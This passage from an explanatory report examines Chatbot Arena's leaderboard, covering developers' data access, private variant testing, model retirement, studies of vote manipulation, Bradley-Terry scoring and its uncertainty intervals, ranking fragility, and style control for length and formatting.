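A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model, so more battles give the developer more information about what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and that 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%.

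LMArena objected to the last figure, which it quoted as 8.8%, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Some of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a free chat site, but showing leading models more often gives their developers more data for improving them.

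Old prompts are useful because people repeat them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from Arena data, they trained three versions of a Cohere model for the same number of steps but with different shares of Arena data. They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with a GPT-4o model judging each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

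| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena objected that this was not a gain on Arena itself, because the test used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. The objection is fair, and the experiment does not show how far the model would have risen with real voters.

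The flat MMLU scores don't establish Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains were specific to Arena. A model's conversation score can rise a lot while its MMLU score hardly changes, as happened with the Vicuna-7B tuned on only about 3,000 conversations. Arena conversations may simply be good training data for a chat assistant. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test the three versions on open-ended prompts from another source.

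Their last main criticism concerned retired models. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. This affected 80% of closed models and 88 to 89% of open ones. A retired model's score is based on the prompts people asked while it was active, and those change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was unusually good at other languages but retired before this shift would have missed the chance to benefit from it.

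Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four models and found that retiring one before a change in the mix of tasks altered the final ranking. But they had chosen models whose strengths differed sharply between tasks. In one pair, the first model won 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement has distorted Arena's.

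### What Arena changed

LMArena first planned to mark a score as "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and to keep the mark until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. On 18 September 2025, it introduced a broader rule that marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model collects enough fresh votes.

The 2026 policy does not specify how many votes are enough, or whether Arena then drops the older ones. If Arena keeps them, some of the excess in the score from selection will remain. Arena can recalculate a score from recent votes, as it did in July 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four rankings, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

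Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them only in part:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant | Arena gives results for unreleased models only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
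| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model if it has a newer version or if several developers offer cheaper and better ones |
| Choose the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The policy still lets a developer test several private variants and release the one that does best. Fresh votes can correct for a lucky score, but outsiders can't see how many variants the developer tried. Willison argued in 2025 that keeping the unreleased variants' scores private also hides how well companies are doing at building useful models.

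### Deliberate manipulation

Voters can try to manipulate the ranking. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but people who can recognise a model from its answers can vote for it regardless of quality. They can also help it by voting against its closest rivals in other battles.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that rankings based on about 55,000 past votes changed substantially when 10% of the votes were adversarial. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that about a thousand votes could shift a model's place in an offline copy of the ranking.

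In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on more than 100,000 real Arena votes covering 55 models. With up to 10,000 strategic votes, they could raise a model by as many as 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move, since a small rise in score took them past several others.

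None of these experiments changed the live ranking, and the main results assume that the manipulator can recognise the models. Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so manipulating 2% of them would take about 100,000. But some of its specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, have only about as many votes as the data set in the experiment, so they are much easier to manipulate.

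Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was also adding logins and another test to tell people from bots. Huang and colleagues estimate that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive, though still possible. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues submitted a vote by computer program despite the protections in place at the time.

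It is harder to defend against people who vote honestly but choose prompts that suit their favourite model, for example in a language it handles unusually well. Fleisig and colleagues found that this could raise a model by up to 15 places. A filter for anomalous voters may not catch them, because each vote can be a fair judgment of the two answers. Arena could instead group similar prompts and give each group a fixed weight, so that submitting more prompts in one language would not increase that language's influence. However, somebody would then have to decide how much each language or topic should matter.

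Developers can also try to raise a model's rank by entering extra models. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding ten copies of a rival that the favoured model usually beats but its competitors do not. This typically raised the favoured model by one to seven places, and by 15 at most. Combining the copies with favourable prompts raised one model by 45 places. They also tested a scoring method that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from copies alone from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

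A developer can also enter near-identical copies of its own model in the hope that one scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena scores from January 2026, and some models gained at least seven places from a single extra copy. The top scores were so close that the first-placed model was expected to beat the 20th only 58% of the time. A "preliminary" tag does not prevent this tactic, because all of the copies are public. More votes reduce the advantage, but each copy still gives the developer another chance at a high score.

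Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If a developer entered two copies of a model and the lower-ranked copy got lucky, its score could not exceed the other's. But an unlucky score for the developer's top choice would also pull down other models that deserved better. To limit this, Arena could apply the rule only when the models' uncertainty ranges overlap, and otherwise trust the votes.

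## How do votes become scores, and how firm are the ranks?

Arena gives each model a single score, and the difference between two scores represents how often one model beats the other. About a hundred votes can establish a gap of 100 points. The leading models are often much closer than that, and when they are nearly level, two or three votes can decide which comes first.

### From odds to scores

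A list of plain win rates would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry method corrects for this. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ, and the odds that model i beats model j are πᵢ to πⱼ:

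P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should therefore win three out of five decisive votes against a model with strength 2. The score θᵢ is the natural logarithm of the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by πᵢ, and writing each strength as e^θ, gives the form that Arena uses:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first model's lead grows. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions, so one score must be fixed to determine the rest. Arena's code set a model called Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*.

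To find the other scores, Arena looks for the values that make the actual votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times model i beat model j, the probability of all the votes together, called the likelihood, is

L = product over all i and j of P(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ

At the maximum, the slope of log L is zero for every score. Working out that slope leads to a simple condition, in which nᵢⱼ is the number of votes on the pair:

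sum over j of wᵢⱼ = sum over j of nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j)

In other words, each model's actual number of wins must equal the number that the scores predict.

### Three models by hand

Suppose three models have met in 300 battles, all of them decisive.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Fitted share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 | 62.1% |
| B against C | 60 | 40 | 62.1% |
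| A against C | 75 | 25 | 72.9% |

A won 135 of its 200 battles, B won 100 and C won 65. The results are symmetrical around B, so B's score can be 0, A's can be d and C's can be −d, which leaves one unknown. The condition for A is

100 / (1 + e^−d) + 100 / (1 + e^−2d) = 135

Trial and error is enough to solve the equation. The left side is 128.9 at d = 0.4, which is too low, and 135.4 at d = 0.5, which is slightly too high. The solution is about d = 0.494, which gives the last column of the table.

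None of the fitted shares matches the votes exactly, because giving each model a single score means that odds must multiply along a chain. A beat B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beat C at the same odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Voters chose A over C 75% of the time, so the fit is a compromise among the three results. With 100 votes per pair, chance could easily explain a discrepancy of this size.

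Arena displays scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one that the higher-scored model wins. A score on this scale is θ times 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, plus a constant. If the constant puts B at 1,000, A has 1,086 points and C has 914. A 100-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 10-point gap to 51.4%.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same scale and curve but change after every game. If two models start at 1,000 and each result can move a score by up to 32 points, a model that wins the first battle and loses the second ends on 998.5. With the same results in the opposite order, it ends on 1,001.5. Giving later results more weight makes some sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve with practice. Arena originally reported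 Elo scores, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, also attribute the instability of Elo rankings to the step-by-step updates, and fit all the votes at once instead.

### Ties and uneven sampling

The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose 45 of 100 voters prefer A, 25 prefer B and 30 declare a tie. A then has 60 wins out of 100, which puts it 70 points ahead. Without the ties, A has 45 wins out of 70 and leads by 102 points. The 64% win rate that corresponds to a 100-point gap on Arena therefore includes ties as half-wins, and the leading model's share of the decisive votes will be higher.

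Ameli and colleagues also tested two formulas that statisticians have proposed for predicting ties on Arena's votes. In the Rao-Kupper formula, a voter declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. In Davidson's formula, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions πᵢ, πⱼ and ν√(πᵢπⱼ), where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 1, two equal models tie a third of the time and two models 400 points apart tie 22% of the time. Both formulas made errors of more than 10% on ties, because they use a single setting for all models, while some pairs tie much more often than others with the same score gap. When Ameli and colleagues gave each model its own tie parameters, the errors fell about a hundredfold.

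Uneven sampling can also distort the scores. Suppose A and C had met 1,000 times instead of 100, again with 75% of the votes for A. The fit would move closer to the result for that pair, and the gap between A and B would grow from 86 to 94 points with no new votes on A against B. To prevent this, Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models meets, which brings the gap in this example back to 86 points.

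The weights make the scores more subject to chance, because the few votes on a rare pair then count heavily. When Arena improved its weighting in July 2025, the uncertainty intervals widened and more models shared a rank.

### How wide the intervals are

Until that update, Arena measured uncertainty with the bootstrap. It randomly resampled its votes to make a set of the same size, in which some votes were repeated and others left out, and recalculated every score. It did this many times to see how much the scores varied. On 23 July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing. Chiang and colleagues had preferred the formula in 2024 because it gave narrower intervals for large samples in their simulation.

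Statisticians call it the sandwich estimator, because one matrix appears on both sides of another:

variance of the scores = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls as the scores move away from their best values, and G measures how much individual votes scatter around the predictions. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right and all battles had equal weight, G would equal H and the result would simplify to H⁻¹. Estimating G from the votes keeps the intervals valid for large samples even when the formula is only an approximation.

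If a model has n decisive votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points, so halving the error takes four times as many votes. The error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 after 10,000.

### Reading ranks from intervals

Arena used to calculate a model's rank by counting the models whose intervals lay entirely above its own and adding one. A hypothetical example shows the weakness of this rule.

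| Model | Score | 95% interval | Old rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,500 | 1,494 to 1,506 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Q | 1,492 | 1,486 to 1,498 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| R | 1,485 | 1,465 to 1,505 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| S | 1,484 | 1,480 to 1,488 | 2 | 2 to 4 |

R and S have almost the same score, but R ranks first because it has fewer votes and so a wider interval. LMArena later called this kind of rank "optimistic" and added the raw rank, which is a model's place in order of score, and the rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place the intervals allow. In LMArena's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, but three Claude models also had a spread that included first place.

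Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If two independent scores each have a 95% interval of ±6 points, a direct test at the 5% level detects any gap above about 8.5 points, yet the intervals still overlap at a gap of 11. Separate intervals also miss some true scores by chance, about six in a set of 129 at the 95% level. To guarantee with 95% probability that no model ranks lower than it deserves, Chiang and colleagues need wider intervals designed to cover all the true scores at once.

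Another approach is to calculate the uncertainty of the ranks directly, but *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) reports that bootstrap methods for ranks can fall short of their stated coverage in some settings. The paper's method also lets the ranking depend on the prompt, so a model can rank high for one kind of request and low for another.

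### Adding terms for known biases

The log-odds of a vote are the difference between two scores. Arena can add terms to that difference, which is how style control adjusts for length and formatting. In May 2026, Arena added two terms to correct biases in a new kind of vote.

Since March 2026, Arena had been converting 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The votes showed a bias towards the answer on the left. They also showed an advantage for models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. With both corrections, the log-odds that the left-hand answer wins could be written as

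θ(left) − θ(right) + β₁D + β₂S

Here D is 1 in a converted chat and 0 in an ordinary battle. S is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only the right-hand one does, and 0 otherwise. Arena names the two terms but does not publish how it codes them or how large the biases are. If the left-hand answer won 53% of converted battles between equal models, β₁ would be 0.12, or 21 points on Arena's scale. The fit estimates β₁ and β₂ together with the scores, so the scores no longer have to account for either effect.

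The company effect matters more for the ranking than the left-hand advantage does. If Arena places models on the left or right at random, every model gets the left-hand advantage about equally often. But users choose the model in a one-model chat, so a popular company's models would more often benefit from matching the earlier turns.

This advantage may not be entirely a bias. Users may prefer an answer that fits the conversation so far, which has nothing to do with how good a model is in general. But some may have chosen that company because they like how its models write, in which case the extra term would remove part of a real preference. The regression can't separate these explanations, so whether to remove the effect is a judgment about what the score should measure.

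Converted chats also differ from ordinary battles in ways that the two terms don't cover. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Arena discards these chats if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from them picks a winner. Since a tie counts as half a win for each model and draws their scores together, the same two models will tend to look further apart in converted chats.

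### Where one score per model fails

In the three-model example, the scores fixed A's odds against C once A's and C's odds against B were known. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected it would fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model.

The suspicion comes from an old argument about choice. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so listeners compare those details and mostly agree on which recording is better. When the recordings are of different pieces, listeners disagree more because their tastes differ. Thurstone's law leads to the same prediction, because impressions of two similar answers are strongly correlated.

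Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the formula, so that the log-odds became k(θᵢ − θⱼ). They fixed k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. A multiplier above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the scores predict.

| Relation | Ties dropped | Ties as half-wins | Davidson's formula | Newer votes (2025), ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
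| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. On Arena's scale, the gap was 105 points instead of the implied 73. Multiplying the predicted gap between two versions of a model by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

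The effect is fairly well established for the older votes, where the 95% interval for versions runs from 1.20 to 1.76. It persisted when the researchers used only English prompts or adjusted for topic. It was absent for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other, so launch timing is an unlikely cause. The newer data, with a thirteenth as many votes, support an effect overall but give little indication of its size for each kind of relative.

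The size of the distortion also depends on how ties are counted. Voters declared a tie in 44% of battles between versions of one model and in 35% of battles between unrelated models. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls the scores of related models closer together and offsets part of the extra decisiveness. The distortion under Arena's rule is therefore closer to the second column of the table than to the first.

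The order of the leaderboard barely changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for this, because a multiplier widens a gap without reversing it and only 185 of the 2,650 pairs in the main analysis were related. The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one. A head-to-head test would measure that better than subtracting two leaderboard scores. The correction may not help much with new models, since its gains in predicting their head-to-head odds were too small to establish.

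The rule is one consequence of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Arena can't test the full axiom because it shows only two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had language models choose among three answers, two of them from closely related models. Adding the second related model's answer took votes mostly from the other related model, as the music example would suggest, but the shift was small and became weaker when they compared choices on the same prompt.

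### How many votes a rank needs

The number of votes needed to separate two models depends on how far the stronger one's win rate is from 50%. Call that distance δ. With n decisive votes, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. For a significant result at the 5% level, it must be 1.96 standard errors from one half. To get such a result in 80% of repeated tests, the true win rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

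n ≈ 1.96 / δ²

For 90% of repeated tests, the constant is 2.63.

| Gap in points | Win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 520 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 51,000 |

These figures assume that all the votes are on the two models in question, but Arena's votes are spread over many pairs. The 1.8 million votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied average only about 218 for each of the 8,256 possible pairs. The scores also draw on each model's battles against others, but this indirect evidence is less efficient. If two models never met and faced only well-measured opponents of equal strength, each would need about 19,000 decisive votes to detect a 10-point gap with the same reliability.

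Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared such requirements with the votes evaluators collect. Among pairs on Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a win rate between 40% and 60%. A pair at either end of that range needs 263 votes for 90% power, and closer pairs need many more. Most of the other pairs were easy to separate, and at the median margin 26 votes would have been enough.

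An inconclusive test may therefore mean only that it had too few votes to detect a difference. Lee suggests estimating the gap, δ, from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes before deciding how many to collect. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full test needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that pilot result is roughly 42% to 70%, and if the true win rate were 53%, the test would need about 2,900 votes. A pilot of this size can reveal a large gap, but it can't reliably estimate how many votes are needed to detect a small one.

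Choosing prompts more carefully might reduce the number of votes needed to tell two models apart. Lee proves that no way of dividing votes among types of prompt helps much in the worst case, when the difference between the models is spread evenly across all types. If a few types account for most of the difference, a small screening round can identify them, and the remaining votes can go to those types. Lee found little such concentration on Arena.

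*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a more optimistic approach. A language model reads the candidate prompts and the earlier comparisons, and predicts which prompts will be most informative. People then vote on the answers to the selected prompts, and only their votes count as evidence. Every prompt keeps some chance of being selected, so the result can still apply to the original mix. This doesn't contradict Lee's proof, because a good predictor may find differences between prompts of the same broad type.

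### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview.

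In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets influence the scores most because a vote's effect is proportional to how unexpected its result is. If a model had a 95% chance of winning but lost, removing that vote raises its score almost twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent.

Even so, removing two votes can close only a tiny gap, not a 50-point lead. For a model with 5,000 battles against typical opponents, removing two such upsets would raise its score by roughly a third of a point. A lead of that size corresponds to a win rate of 50.05%, while the standard error of the score would be more than five points. The result therefore shows that the two models were too close for either to be meaningfully ranked first.

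The leader usually stays first when votes are removed at random. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97%. On the other rankings they tested, randomly removing 1% never changed the leader. The two votes matter so much only because the method searched the entire data set for the most damaging ones.

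Using intervals helps less than one might expect. Under Arena's old interval-based ranks, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. But this is a weaker kind of change, since it only requires one interval to start or stop overlapping another, and a fixed cutoff always leaves some models close to it.

The ranking from human votes on MT-Bench was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-Bench used expert voters and carefully written questions. The comparison doesn't establish that explanation, because MT-Bench ranked only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when its leader is further ahead. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the leader in a ranking of teams, so this sensitivity isn't unique to crowds of anonymous voters.

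Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to reversing and adding votes. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed the leader by reversing three votes or adding nine. Reversing takes fewer votes because it removes a win from one side and gives it to the other. When only removing votes, their method needed five removals, while Huang and colleagues' method needed two. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible number, so the true minimum may be lower than either result.

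They also applied a stricter test, in which a lower model must overtake the one above it by enough that their intervals no longer overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average, and for some rankings even changing 5% of the votes was not enough. Random changes to 30 votes had almost no effect on the overall order. But when Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential of the 64 models in the Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 others changed rank, one of them by ten places.

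### The cost of watching a live ranking

All the intervals described so far are valid for a single check after a fixed number of votes. People can check a live leaderboard every day, and each check is another chance for an interval to be wrong. Someone who waits until the intervals separate and then announces a winner will often do so when an interval is wrong.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 test questions to measure how often repeated checks of the results produce false rankings. With one planned check, standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another in fewer than 4% of runs. With 200 checks, the same methods did so at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. The simulation used scores on shared questions rather than votes between pairs of models, but repeated checks cause the same problem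 for votes.

Anytime-valid methods let anyone check the result after every vote by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. For example, a gambler might start with one dollar and stake a fixed share of their money on model A in every battle against B. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Anyone checking the votes can therefore declare A better as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars.

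*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to battles. Its method, SERPANT, runs a separate bet for each ordering of each pair of models and lets the choice of the next pair depend on earlier votes. To limit the risk of even one false statement in the whole ranking, it raises the target in proportion to the number of bets. With 129 models there are 16,512 bets, so each gambler must reach about 330,000 dollars instead of 20.

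For a 10-point gap, a gambler who staked the ideal share would typically need about 7,200 votes to reach 20 dollars and 31,000 to reach 330,000 dollars. The higher target takes only about four times as many votes because money in a favourable bet grows exponentially. SERPANT can save some of these votes because once it has placed A above B and B above C, it places A above C without having to settle that pair directly.

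## What does a preference vote measure?

A voter may prefer an answer because it is more accurate or more useful, but also because it is longer, easier to scan, friendlier or closer to what the voter already believed. Some votes are nearly random. Collecting more votes averages out the randomness but doesn't separate the other reasons.

If votes track quality, people who check the facts should mostly pick the same winners as the voters. Accurate answers should still win when both answers are the same length and have a similar layout. The same person should also give the same verdict on the same pair a week later, but Arena's data can't show whether this happens, because each battle gets one vote from one person.

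### Voters compared with fact-checkers

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, listed as experts in the table, fact-check and rejudge Arena battles. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and did not know which model had written which answer. Every battle paired GPT-4-Turbo with one of two weaker models.

| | Battles with Llama-2-13b | Battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
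| Voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but the agreement rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two people who each picked it 85% of the time without reading anything would agree in about 75% of cases. If every verdict picked a winner, chance agreement between voters and expert 1 on the battles against Llama would be 74.6%, slightly above the actual rate. For expert 2 on the battles against GPT-3.5, it would be 70.7%, well below the actual 83.1%. Ties would lower these chance levels, and each agreement rate has a standard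 error of at least three points, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of individual votes.

The win rates are more reassuring. Both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the voters did, so the voters' mistakes narrowed the gap between the models without reversing it. On Arena's scale, GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13b would be about 250 points based on the voters' choices and 370 based on expert 1's. Two models that are closer in quality could be ranked in the wrong order if voters overlooked more errors by one than by the other.

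### What moves a vote

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tried to separate the reasons behind 128,317 English-language votes from Arena, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, and they recorded thirteen features of style, such as length, tables and tone. They estimated how much each one changes an answer's odds of winning when the others stay the same.

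| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Has a positive tone | 51% |
| Sounds tentative | 48% |

These figures are for a voter with average tastes who doesn't reject both answers. An answer with bad mistakes loses most votes, but smaller mistakes matter less than length. An answer one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long. The analysis holds accuracy fixed, so longer answers don't win only because they are more accurate, though they may be more complete. The accuracy scores also contain errors. A second judge placed 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). Random errors in the scores would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

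People may not know that they reward length. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from people who first said how much various qualities mattered to them, then rated up to four answers to each of their opening prompts. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings by 1,396 people. The participants had given factual accuracy an average importance of 89 out of 100, and the survey had not asked about length. Yet length had the strongest link to their ratings, which were 5.6 points higher out of 100 for each standard deviation of length. Relevance to the prompt was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower.

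Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so they may have used length as a sign of how informative an answer was. That would have been reasonable in PRISM, where the median answer was only 57 words long. Extra length seems to matter less once answers are long. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, in *What Wins a Vote?*. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 45% among shorter answers but by only 6% among longer ones.

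### How style control works

In August 2024, Arena's developers introduced a way to remove the effect of length and formatting from the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of a win for the left-hand answer became

θ(left) − θ(right) + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄

The Z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Z₁, the length term, is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total for both answers. A 20-token difference therefore gives a Z₁ of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

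Each coefficient γ is the change in log-odds per unit difference in that feature, for a given pair of models and fixed values of the other features. Suppose γ₁ were 0.5 and the two answers had 600 and 200 tokens. Z₁ would be 0.5, so the longer answer would gain 0.25 in log-odds, or 43 points on Arena's scale. Between equal models, it would win 56% of the time. The fit can separate this effect from the models' scores because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If models win more often when their answers are relatively long, γ₁ will be positive, and the score of a model that always writes long answers will no longer include the points it gained from length.

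Length had by far the largest coefficient. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama-3.1-405B to third. Arena has since made the adjusted ranking its default.

Arena later tested an extension that also adjusts for emoji and tone. Answers with a very positive tone had won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers had also won 54% of battles against neutral ones, probably because some users had asked the models to insult them. Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking.

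These tone figures don't control for which model wrote the answer, or for its accuracy or length. Fradkin and colleagues controlled for all three and found that a positive tone raised the win rate only to 51%. They used fewer tone categories, so the results aren't directly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of a cheerful tone may come from the models that use it.

### Is good formatting a bias?

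Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may include a step that a shorter one left out. An adjustment that removes the effect of formatting and length on votes may therefore remove part of the quality that voters were rewarding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

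The argument for style control is that a developer can easily make a model write longer answers with more bold text, which could raise its unadjusted rank even if the answers were no more helpful. The adjusted score estimates which model voters would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length with similar formatting. This is useful to someone who plans to tell the model how to format its answers, but less useful to someone who will use the model in its default style.

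Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether style control makes the ranking match capability tests more closely, as it should if it mainly removes a bias. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The formatting-adjusted ranking also correlated slightly less than the raw one with each of six other tests, though all of these differences could be due to chance. The results therefore give no sign of a closer match. But most of these tests cover science, mathematics or coding, so they can't show which ranking better reflects the quality of advice or writing.

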